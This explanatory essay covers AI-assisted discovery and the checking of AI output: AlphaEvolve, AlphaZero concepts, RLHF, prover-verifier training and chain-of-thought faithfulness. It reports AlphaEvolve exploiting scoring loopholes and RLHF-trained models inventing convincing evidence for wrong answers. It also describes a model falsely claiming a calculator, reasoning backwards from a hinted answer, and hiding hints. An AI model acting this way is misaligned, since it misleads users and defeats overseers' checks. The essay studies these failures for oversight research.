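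In "generalizer mode", AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of a problem. This is harder, but a successful program contains a general rule. One example concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. For a grid of p × p × p points, where p is a prime such as 5 or 13 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with

¼p³ + ⅞p² − ⅛

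points. At p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. The researchers got simpler and more general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve less, giving it only its best solutions for small cases.

A readable construction may still need human work. AlphaEvolve proposed constructing Nikodym sets, which are related to Kakeya sets, from complicated surfaces that another AI system, Deep Think, had trouble analysing. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and got a better construction than AlphaEvolve's.

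Someone who reads only the final program also can't see much of what people contributed. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve kept producing mediocre Nikodym sets until the researchers told it that a certain smaller size was possible, though not how to reach it. Its results improved immediately and eventually reached that size. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

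Readers also cannot tell from the code which changes mattered. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four later systems that work similarly. In a typical mathematical run, the best program became a third longer, and the number of numerical constants in it grew by 70%. Adjusting such constants was the most common kind of edit. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

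To find out how much the constants mattered, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and tuned only the numbers, not the structure, using a standard method and 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. A mathematician looking for a new idea in the final code might therefore be studying an older idea with better numbers. FunSearch's symmetry avoided this problem because the researchers tested it separately and then used it to make further progress.

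When a program is too complicated to learn from, people can often still check its result. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve rewrote a program that took about five hours to produce a limit on the exponent, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying matrices has to grow with their size. The researchers then rounded the program's answer to exact fractions and recalculated everything without the small errors of ordinary computer arithmetic, so people can trust the limit even if they can't follow the program. OpenAI superseded the limit in November 2026 by proving that the exponent is exactly 9/4, but the same kind of check works for other numerical results.

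### One program for a family of experiments

In *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models* (2024), Arlt, Krenn and colleagues applied the idea behind generalizer mode to physics. A design for one quantum experiment can work without showing how to build a larger version. They therefore used a language model to write code that generates a family of designs, one for each number of particles, an approach they call meta-design.

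One of their target families begins with a four-particle state that combines xxxy, xxyx, yyxy and yyyx, where each letter gives the state of one particle. In every string, the first half is all x or all y, and the second half contains a single y. The six-particle version follows the same pattern with six strings, including xxxxxy and yyyyxx, and the eight-particle version has eight. A successful program has to generate a working experiment for each size.

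For this family the code was correct at all three sizes, and the paper lists no previously known solution. The code for some other families was correct at only two sizes, so a physicist should not assume that code which works for four and six particles will work for eight, or that code which works for eight will work for ten. But the physicist can read the code and try to work out whether its rule continues, which is much harder with three unrelated designs.

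### Looking for ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and its search procedure explores how the game might continue. It plays far better than any human, but its output is only a move and some calculated variations.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had shown that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, the numbers its units produce for a given position. That method finds only concepts people can already name. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't know.

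The researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. One of the layers they used has 16,384 units, but suppose a layer had only three, with activations of 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred line and 3, 1 and 1 in a rejected one. The direction (0, 1, 0) picks out the second number and scores the lines 5 and 1, so it could represent something the preferred line has more of. The researchers looked for a direction that used as few units as possible and scored the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For concepts that a good plan avoids, they reversed the comparison.

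This produced many directions, including familiar ideas and quirks of a single position, so the researchers filtered them.

To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.

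To test for novelty, the researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the activations on AlphaZero's games than from those on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would have passed both filters. A concept that passes is unusual compared with a sample of human games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, but a human player may still have had the idea.

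*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, also reported some evidence that such directions affect play. When the researchers strengthened directions for known human concepts inside the network, it solved more puzzles that called for those concepts. The comparable test for the new concepts was whether another player, artificial or human, could learn them.

### Four grandmasters

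The players were four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The split between puzzles used before and after the teaching was random. The players never saw a name or description for any concept, because the method doesn't provide one.

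| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6%, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16.) Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster playing White moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the squares around Black's king, which makes up for the apparent waste of time. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing this, the grandmaster called the move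 "clever". The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved gaining space even if it meant losing a pawn. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before being taught the concept, but rejected the corresponding move in a new puzzle afterwards. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

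The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues call this statistically significant and give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls, the standard error can't be much below 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than they report.

It is also unclear what caused the grandmasters' improvement. The artificial student could be compared with another copy trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though the researchers think this is less likely with players who already look for unusual ideas. The later puzzles may also have been easier, despite the random split. But the scoring may have hidden some learning, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and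 then chose a different one. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept, which seems right because it had only four participants.

If the players did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, and a player who recognises when to provoke a pawn may be unable to state the general rule. The researchers describe the concepts tentatively and say they are hard to label without oversimplifying them. By contrast, anyone who reads about FunSearch's symmetry can state it and test it. Outsiders also can't repeat the whole chess study, because AlphaZero's code and games are not public.

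### Duede and Durán on opaque methods

In both projects, people used discoveries from systems they couldn't fully understand. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Eamon Duede (2022) argues that this is often harmless. He draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with ideas, and the context of justification, in which they show that the ideas are right. For example, a mathematician can check a proof without understanding the dream that suggested the theorem. Duede thinks a neural network's opacity matters when people treat its output as a finding in its own right, but not when they use it only to decide what to investigate.

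One example comes from knot theory. Mathematicians suspected a link between the geometry of a knot and an algebraic quantity called its signature, so they trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. The network was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance, so some link probably existed. They then found which three measurements influenced the prediction most and used them to write down a conjecture. The conjecture had counterexamples, so they revised it and proved the new version with a proof that doesn't mention the network.

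Duede argues that finding the three measurements did not amount to looking inside the network, because the step concerned only the inputs, which everyone could already read, and the mathematicians could have found the same measurements more slowly by trying different combinations. This argument seems good, and the proof would be just as sound if the argument failed.

Many AI outputs never get an independent proof. Duede thinks that a network's past accuracy usually falls short of what scientists require, and says in a footnote that nobody had yet established another way to show its outputs were reliable. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Juan Durán tries to provide one. His view, computational reliabilism, is that a person can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works, as long as it gives true outputs most of the time.

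Durán names three kinds of evidence for reliability that come from outside those workings: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and the social processes through which a research community accepts it. He compares this to how biologists trust a microscope because its makers used the laws of optics, trained people operate it, and other scientists can accept or reject what the operators report.

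Durán does not think high accuracy alone justifies believing a network's output. He discusses a network that sorted ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. He argues that its developers still had no justification for believing that someone was a criminal because of their face. Showing which facial features the network used would not have helped, because that would only repeat how the network reached its answer.

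This example also raises a problem for Durán. We reject the face classifier because we have good reasons to think that faces don't reveal criminality, but in a new field, people may not know enough to spot a similar mistake. Durán says that reliability indicators confer reliability but leaves aside how. A critic can fairly ask how to tell a good indicator from a misleading one when nobody knows the right answers.

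### A chess move and a mathematical construction

In one of Schut and colleagues' positions, White's queen and rooks are close to Black's exposed king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

On Duede's view, a grandmaster can treat the queen move as a suggestion. If analysis convinces the player that the move works, AlphaZero's opacity doesn't matter. But nobody can examine every continuation of a complicated chess position, so the independent justification will usually be incomplete, and the player will rely partly on AlphaZero's strength.

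Durán's view can account for that reliance. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for decades, and players constantly test the programs' recommendations. This is good evidence that the queen move is strong, even for someone who can't explain it. Schut and colleagues relied on AlphaZero in a similar way when they marked a grandmaster's answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. But in the 2023 version of their paper, they mention research suggesting that adversarial changes to AlphaZero's inputs can mislead it, so it may be less reliable in positions designed to fool it than its record in normal games suggests.

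Duede's view is enough for the 512-point cap set, because somebody can check every pair of points without relying on Codey. Duede and Davey go further and hold that, because a human mathematician verified the set, the knowledge did not come directly from the computer's output. Durán's view fits the whole FunSearch system badly, since 136 of 140 runs failed to find the set. It fits the evaluator much better, because a simple counting program can be reliable even when nearly everything it receives is poor.

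Evaluators can also be flawed, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the scoring. For example, if an evaluator checked only certain points to see whether a function was positive, a program could earn high scores with functions that were negative in between, and those scores would be evidence of a bad evaluator.

Constructions that must work for infinitely many cases are harder to justify. The evaluator tested AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets on many primes, which gave good reason to expect the pattern to continue but did not prove that it would. In three dimensions, Deep Think wrote a proof and another system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions, there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. The proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

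Both philosophers focus mainly on when a belief is justified, but a justified belief can still be of limited use. A player who trusts AlphaZero has good reason to move the queen to c1, but may not know how to continue if Black replies with a move that AlphaZero's analysis didn't cover.

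## Answers trained to convince and answers trained to be checked

AlphaZero chooses a move without explaining it, but a language model can write an argument for any answer. A reader who has no time to check the answer another way may judge it by how clear and convincing the argument seems. How reliable that judgment is depends on what developers rewarded the model for. In 2024, one group of researchers rewarded models for answers that people would probably approve of, and another rewarded models for answers that a weaker model could check.

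### Training on approval

Developers train most chatbots partly on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

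The last step doesn't separately test whether an answer is true. If people tend to approve of answers that quote statistics, the reward model will probably score those answers highly. The language model can then raise its scores by quoting statistics, including invented ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their reading task, a small model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences between chatbot answers. In their programming task, another small model wrote Python programs. A pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for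 passing each problem's two simplest tests.

They then asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which were which. In the reading task, 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Judges earned more money for correct judgements.

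| Task | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. Suppose a reader judges 100 answers, 50 of them wrong, at the rates in the second row. The reader would accept about 23 of the wrong answers before the training and about 35 after it. For programs, the number would rise from about 15 to 24. The 58.5% error rate in the first row is higher than a coin toss would give. Since only about half the answers were right, these judges must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

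The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the difference came from the answers and not from a lack of effort. Before the training, the reading model's argument sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which judges noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One argument included made-up economic figures about open-access journals, and the judge cited them as a reason to agree.

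The trained programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, and its judge found an error with the first test.

### A flaw in the experiment

This paper became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, give good reasons to doubt that it shows this. They read the code and found that the training software had cut off the passages after a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The input to the reward models did not include the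 passages.

The judges could therefore look things up in a text that the model had mostly not seen. In training, the model had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model could score an argument only by how good it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues reran the training with general preferences, but used whole passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges often can't check long texts either, but the original paper had not mentioned this.

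The critics did not repeat the human tests or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problems. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. The experiment still supports a narrower finding, that when nothing in the training distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and even people who have the source text may not notice.

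Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correctness directly. Accuracy went up, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than under the other rewards. But in the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure.

### A solver, an adversary and a checker

Unconvincing explanations of right answers are a problem too, because a reader may reject them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with primary-school arithmetic problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). When they rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging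 these solutions as in judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

Their remedy uses a large model as the solver and a much smaller one, trained with about a thousandth of the computing power, as the checker. (They call them the prover and the verifier.) The training goes in rounds:

1. The checker learns to predict which solutions are correct, using a mixture of right and wrong ones whose answers the researchers know.
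2. The solver receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the checker finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the checker finds convincing.
3. The new solutions go into the checker's training data, and a fresh checker learns from them. Tricks that worked in one round are then less likely to work in the next.

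Ideally, the helpful solver would produce only correct solutions and the checker would accept all of them, which is called completeness. The checker would also reject every wrong solution that an adversarial solver of the same kind could produce, which is called soundness. Neural networks can only approximate these conditions.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky solver correctly calculated that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that five times 9 is 36. By the third round, it was multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in that solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

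The researchers tested the helpful solutions on 75 people, who had 45 seconds for each and no paper or calculator. Over the rounds, people judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end they did as well as they had with the solver's original, simpler solutions, even though nobody had trained the solver on human judgements of clarity. This suggests that a small model can partly stand in for a human reader.

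The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but that result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected it. The method also depends on the checker's size. Training was unstable when the checker had a ten-thousandth of the solver's computing power, and a checker as large as the solver didn't become harder to fool.

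### The cost of legibility

The helpful solver improved only about half as much as the model trained for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful solver was correct 60% of the time and the model trained for correctness 80%. This difference is known as the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated this loss of accuracy because the solver had to work out the answer in the same text that the checker would read. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to write up the solution.

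Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then froze it and trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form that a checker could judge. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, and did so in 99.8% of test problems. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and the translated solutions were right for 56.9%. A single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. Part of that gap may instead be because the single model was given no space to work out the answer before writing its proof.

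The separation removed almost all of the loss in accuracy, but nobody has shown that it helps human readers. Kim and Lee did not test any, and observed only that the translations became shorter and better structured. Readers can use a translated solution to check the answer, but it may not show how the solver found that answer.

Recent models may also have become harder to follow as they have improved. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this without human readers by giving weaker models longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and recording how often they then reach the right answer. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively poorly. That fits what Kirchner and colleagues saw when they rewarded only correct answers, although a weaker model and a person may find different things hard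 to follow.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Code is the kind of AI work that people now most need to check in bulk. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that AI systems at OpenAI and elsewhere quickly produce more code than people can review thoroughly.

One proposed aid is to have AI annotate the code with assertions, statements that should be true whenever the program runs. For a sorting function, one assertion might be that no number in the output is larger than the next. This assertion is correct but incomplete, because a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

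*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions of varying quality. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Poor explanations in plain language made them less accurate and more confident. The estimated effect would lower a programmer's accuracy from, say, 60% to about 47%. Unlike Wen and colleagues' result, this one doesn't depend on a particular way of training the model, so a poor explanation can mislead readers even if the model was never rewarded for being convincing.

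AI can also review code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports very small tests with one bug planted in each of five Python functions. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule for century years. When finding the bugs required knowledge of a particular field, and the reviewing models had no specification of what the code should do, detection ranged from none of the runs to all of them. A reviewer without a specification is like someone who sees the list 3, 5, 8 without the request that produced it.

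In a talk about the review system, Trębacz said that OpenAI used it on every proposed change to its internal code and that 80% of reactions were positive. Trębacz also warned that developers might rely on it too much and that models might learn to get around its checks. Positive reactions help show whether engineers want the tool, but they are a form of human approval, so they can't show how many serious bugs it missed.

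### Is checking easier than producing?

All these methods assume that people, perhaps with help, can check work they couldn't easily have produced. Jan Leike, a co-author of the prover-verifier paper, defended this assumption on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, saying that evaluation is easier than generation "for a lot of tasks that we care about". He hopes AI will do much of the research on making AI systems safe while people check the results.

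The standard example is Sudoku. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a puzzle can take a long time to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. Most computer scientists believe that a large class of problems is hard to solve but easy to check, which is roughly the conjecture that P does not equal NP.

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives everyday examples of things that are easier to judge than to do. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. A paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, may take more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept one.

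The conference figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree may both be wrong. Leike concedes several exceptions to the idea that checking is easier than producing. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory. Rewriting a program that might be malicious, and is therefore too risky to run, could be easier than finding the hidden flaw.

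The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the exceptions matter more than the rule. He argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that P and NP give a misleading picture, because NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that eventually stops. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a single word, but no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will stop.

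Several commenters answered that if it isn't clear that a program will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one or a proof. Another commenter pointed out that multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but someone who receives only the product will struggle to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The check is quick if the two primes are included. Kirchner and colleagues' training tries to make a language model's answers similarly easy to check by rewarding the model for including what the checker needs. Formal proof checking is the most complete form of this approach.

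Wentworth replied that the trouble comes from adversaries and from claims that cover every case. It may be easy to confirm that a program has a particular security hole once somebody points it out, but much harder to confirm that it has none. A commenter defended delegation, arguing that AI systems could point out such flaws and citing a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, where laypeople can quickly recognise the tricks once someone explains them. Another commenter objected that fixing one reported flaw after another never gives you good reason to believe that none is left.

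The experiments support parts of both positions. People judge short arithmetic solutions more accurately when the author has an incentive to make them checkable. But programmers who assessed assertions missed about half of the incorrect ones, even though they only had to find a flaw in front of them. Neither result provides much evidence about whether people could rule out every flaw in a large program written by a system trying to hide one.

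Wentworth explains why the disagreement matters in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which compares his views with those of fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If checking is generally easy, people can safely delegate almost anything, including AI safety research, but if it isn't, they will get work that is good only in the respects they can check. For example, someone buying a chair can see its colour and price in the shop but may need months to find out that it hurts their back.

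Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book that *If Anyone Builds It* accompanies, goes further and argues that people can't make a much more intelligent system safe by inspecting its plans, because a plan could work through facts about the world that they don't know. Someone from the Middle Ages could study a correct design for an air conditioner without realising that it would blow cold air. This is a serious objection to relying on inspection, though less so where people can safely test the result first, as they could with the air conditioner.

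### The Go master

Jan Kulveit objects in *Limits to Legibility* that asking for checkable reasons can make the work worse. He begins with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Like AlphaZero, it combines a search with a neural network that judges positions. The search can be written out as a sequence of positions, but the network's judgement, which draws on a huge number of earlier games, is hard to put into words.

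Kulveit thinks human experts are similar. A Go master who has to justify every move, and play whichever move has the best justification, will play much worse, he argues, because so much of a master's skill consists of judgements that can't be spelled out. The master may also choose a move by feel and then find an argument for it. If a critic refutes that argument, the master may give up a good move, even though the argument was never the reason for choosing it.

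The master in the example could be asked to play only moves that can be justified in words, or to play freely and explain the moves afterwards. The first demand would probably weaken the master's play, since it excludes good moves. The second would leave the play unaffected, though the explanation might be invented. The prover-verifier experiments make a similar comparison. Kirchner and colleagues' solver had to find answers and justify them in the same text, and its accuracy suffered. Kim and Lee let the solver work first and had another model explain, which preserved the accuracy but left open whether the explanation matched how the solver had reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues also mention that such training could not easily help with recognising a face.

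Kulveit suggests that experts who give a judgement without explaining it say what experience it rests on and how often similar judgements have been right, so that people don't accept it blindly. In his example, someone doubts that a friend would benefit from a system for organising tasks. This person mentions having met about a hundred comparable people and says that such feelings have proved right more than half the time, instead of citing weak studies found afterwards. That is more honest, but "more than half" is a poor record if most people don't benefit from the system, because always predicting failure would also be right more than half the time.

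A Go master has a much better record, since every game has a winner and anyone can count the wins. A spectator can therefore trust the master's move without hearing an argument for it, much as Durán would trust a reliable algorithm. But the record covers only the kinds of games the master has played. Leike notes that people have found simple ways to beat Go programs that are otherwise far stronger than any human.

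Many judgements have no such record. Kulveit thinks the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky about AI comes largely from this kind of unspoken judgement, and that a newcomer listening to them is like a beginner watching two Go masters disagree about a position. The beginner could ask the masters to play it out, but the newcomer can't test predictions about systems nobody has built yet this way and has to rely on the arguments, even if those aren't what convinced Christiano or Yudkowsky.

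## A language model's written reasoning

Kulveit's Go master might choose a move by feel and find an argument for it afterwards, and a spectator could not tell that this had happened. A language model's stated reasons can likewise differ from what produced its answer, but people can experiment on a model much more freely than on a Go master. They can trace the computation behind an answer, add a hint to the question, or change a line of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

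### Why models write out their steps

A language model produces each token by running the text so far through its network's layers. The number of layers is normally fixed, which limits how many sequential steps of calculation one run can perform. The model can get past this limit by writing down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input to the next run. To work out 17 × 24, for example, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Then it only has to add two numbers that are already in the text. Researchers call this kind of text a chain of thought.

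Developers now train many models to write a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI does this with reinforcement learning, and its models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Many users never see this text in full. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) note that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information omitted from the final answer. Customers may get a summary instead. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

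A reader can't tell from a chain of thought alone how faithful it is, meaning how closely the stated reasoning matches the computation that produced the answer. This is true even if every step is correct. A chain of thought looks like a record of how the model reached its answer because its steps follow in order and come before the answer. But models learned to write this way partly from text in which people explained themselves, and they can reproduce the form of an explanation without using the stated steps to reach the answer. Training on human approval can also reward explanations for being convincing.

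### How Anthropic traced an answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million components called features, because a typical neuron, the network's basic unit, seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Only a few hundred features are active at any point in a text, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Like the chess concepts from AlphaZero, features come without names, so the researchers labeled them by looking at the texts that activate them.

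For one prompt at a time, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They call the resulting map of the computation an attribution graph. They remove the weakest parts and group similar features by hand. Because the map describes the substitute model, they test it on the real model by suppressing or adding some features and checking whether the answer changes as the map predicts.

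One prompt was a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the map, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The map also had a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had worked out the state as an intermediate step without writing it down.

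### 36 + 59

The same method gave a stranger picture of how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network works with rough sizes, so features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate features for a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits. The model has memorised the single-digit addition table, so features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate features for a sum ending in 5. Neither path alone contains the answer, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

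The researchers could disturb one path while leaving the other mostly alone. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the rough estimate remained and the model confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The researchers advise against reading too much into the exact numbers.

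Features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in a list of scientific references, although nobody had asked for a sum. They were active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, and 1959 + 36 = 1995, so the model could find the year by adding. When the researchers replaced these features with those for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

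When asked how it had got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. A reader could use this method to verify that 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't match the computation that the researchers traced. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas it learned to add as training adjusted its parameters. Because these processes are separate, the description need not match the calculation.

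In this example, the researchers asked for a one-word answer first, so the explanation came too late to affect it. If the model had written out the school method first, it could have used the 15 and the carried 1 to work out the answer. The example therefore doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is unfaithful.

### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three pieces of reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. In one, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The map showed that it found the square root of 64, as its text implied, so the reasoning was faithful.

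In the other two cases, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and think it was guessing.

In the other case, the model had to find a cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The map showed features for 4 and 5 leading to 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5, and the model gave 0.8 as the cosine. It had worked backwards from the suggested answer but wrote its steps as though it had calculated the cosine first. The true cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a reader with a calculator could have found the error, but could not have told where the 0.8 came from.

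The researchers then varied the answer that the user suggested. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the suggested answer. On the square-root problem, it always gave 8 as the square root of 64 and reached the right answer, despite some second-guessing. This test doesn't require a map of the model's internal computation, so anyone who can put questions to a model can run it.

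The maps have serious limits. They gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Even in these cases, the maps captured only a small fraction of what the model did. The researchers also had a good idea of what they might find in the cosine problems, which someone auditing a model often would not. The method leaves out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on, so it can't explain why the model used the suggested answer. Because the maps are incomplete, the lack of a carrying step in the map for 36 + 59 is good evidence that the model didn't carry, but not proof.

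### Hints that change the answer

Researchers can test reasoning on a much larger scale by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that points to one of the options. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and have another model judge whether the first model mentions the hint in its reasoning. If the model switches on 40 questions out of 100 and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, it has a mention rate of 25%.

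That was the average rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints 39% of the time. The experiment used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured one option. A reader would therefore usually have found an argument for the new answer but no mention of the hint that prompted the switch.

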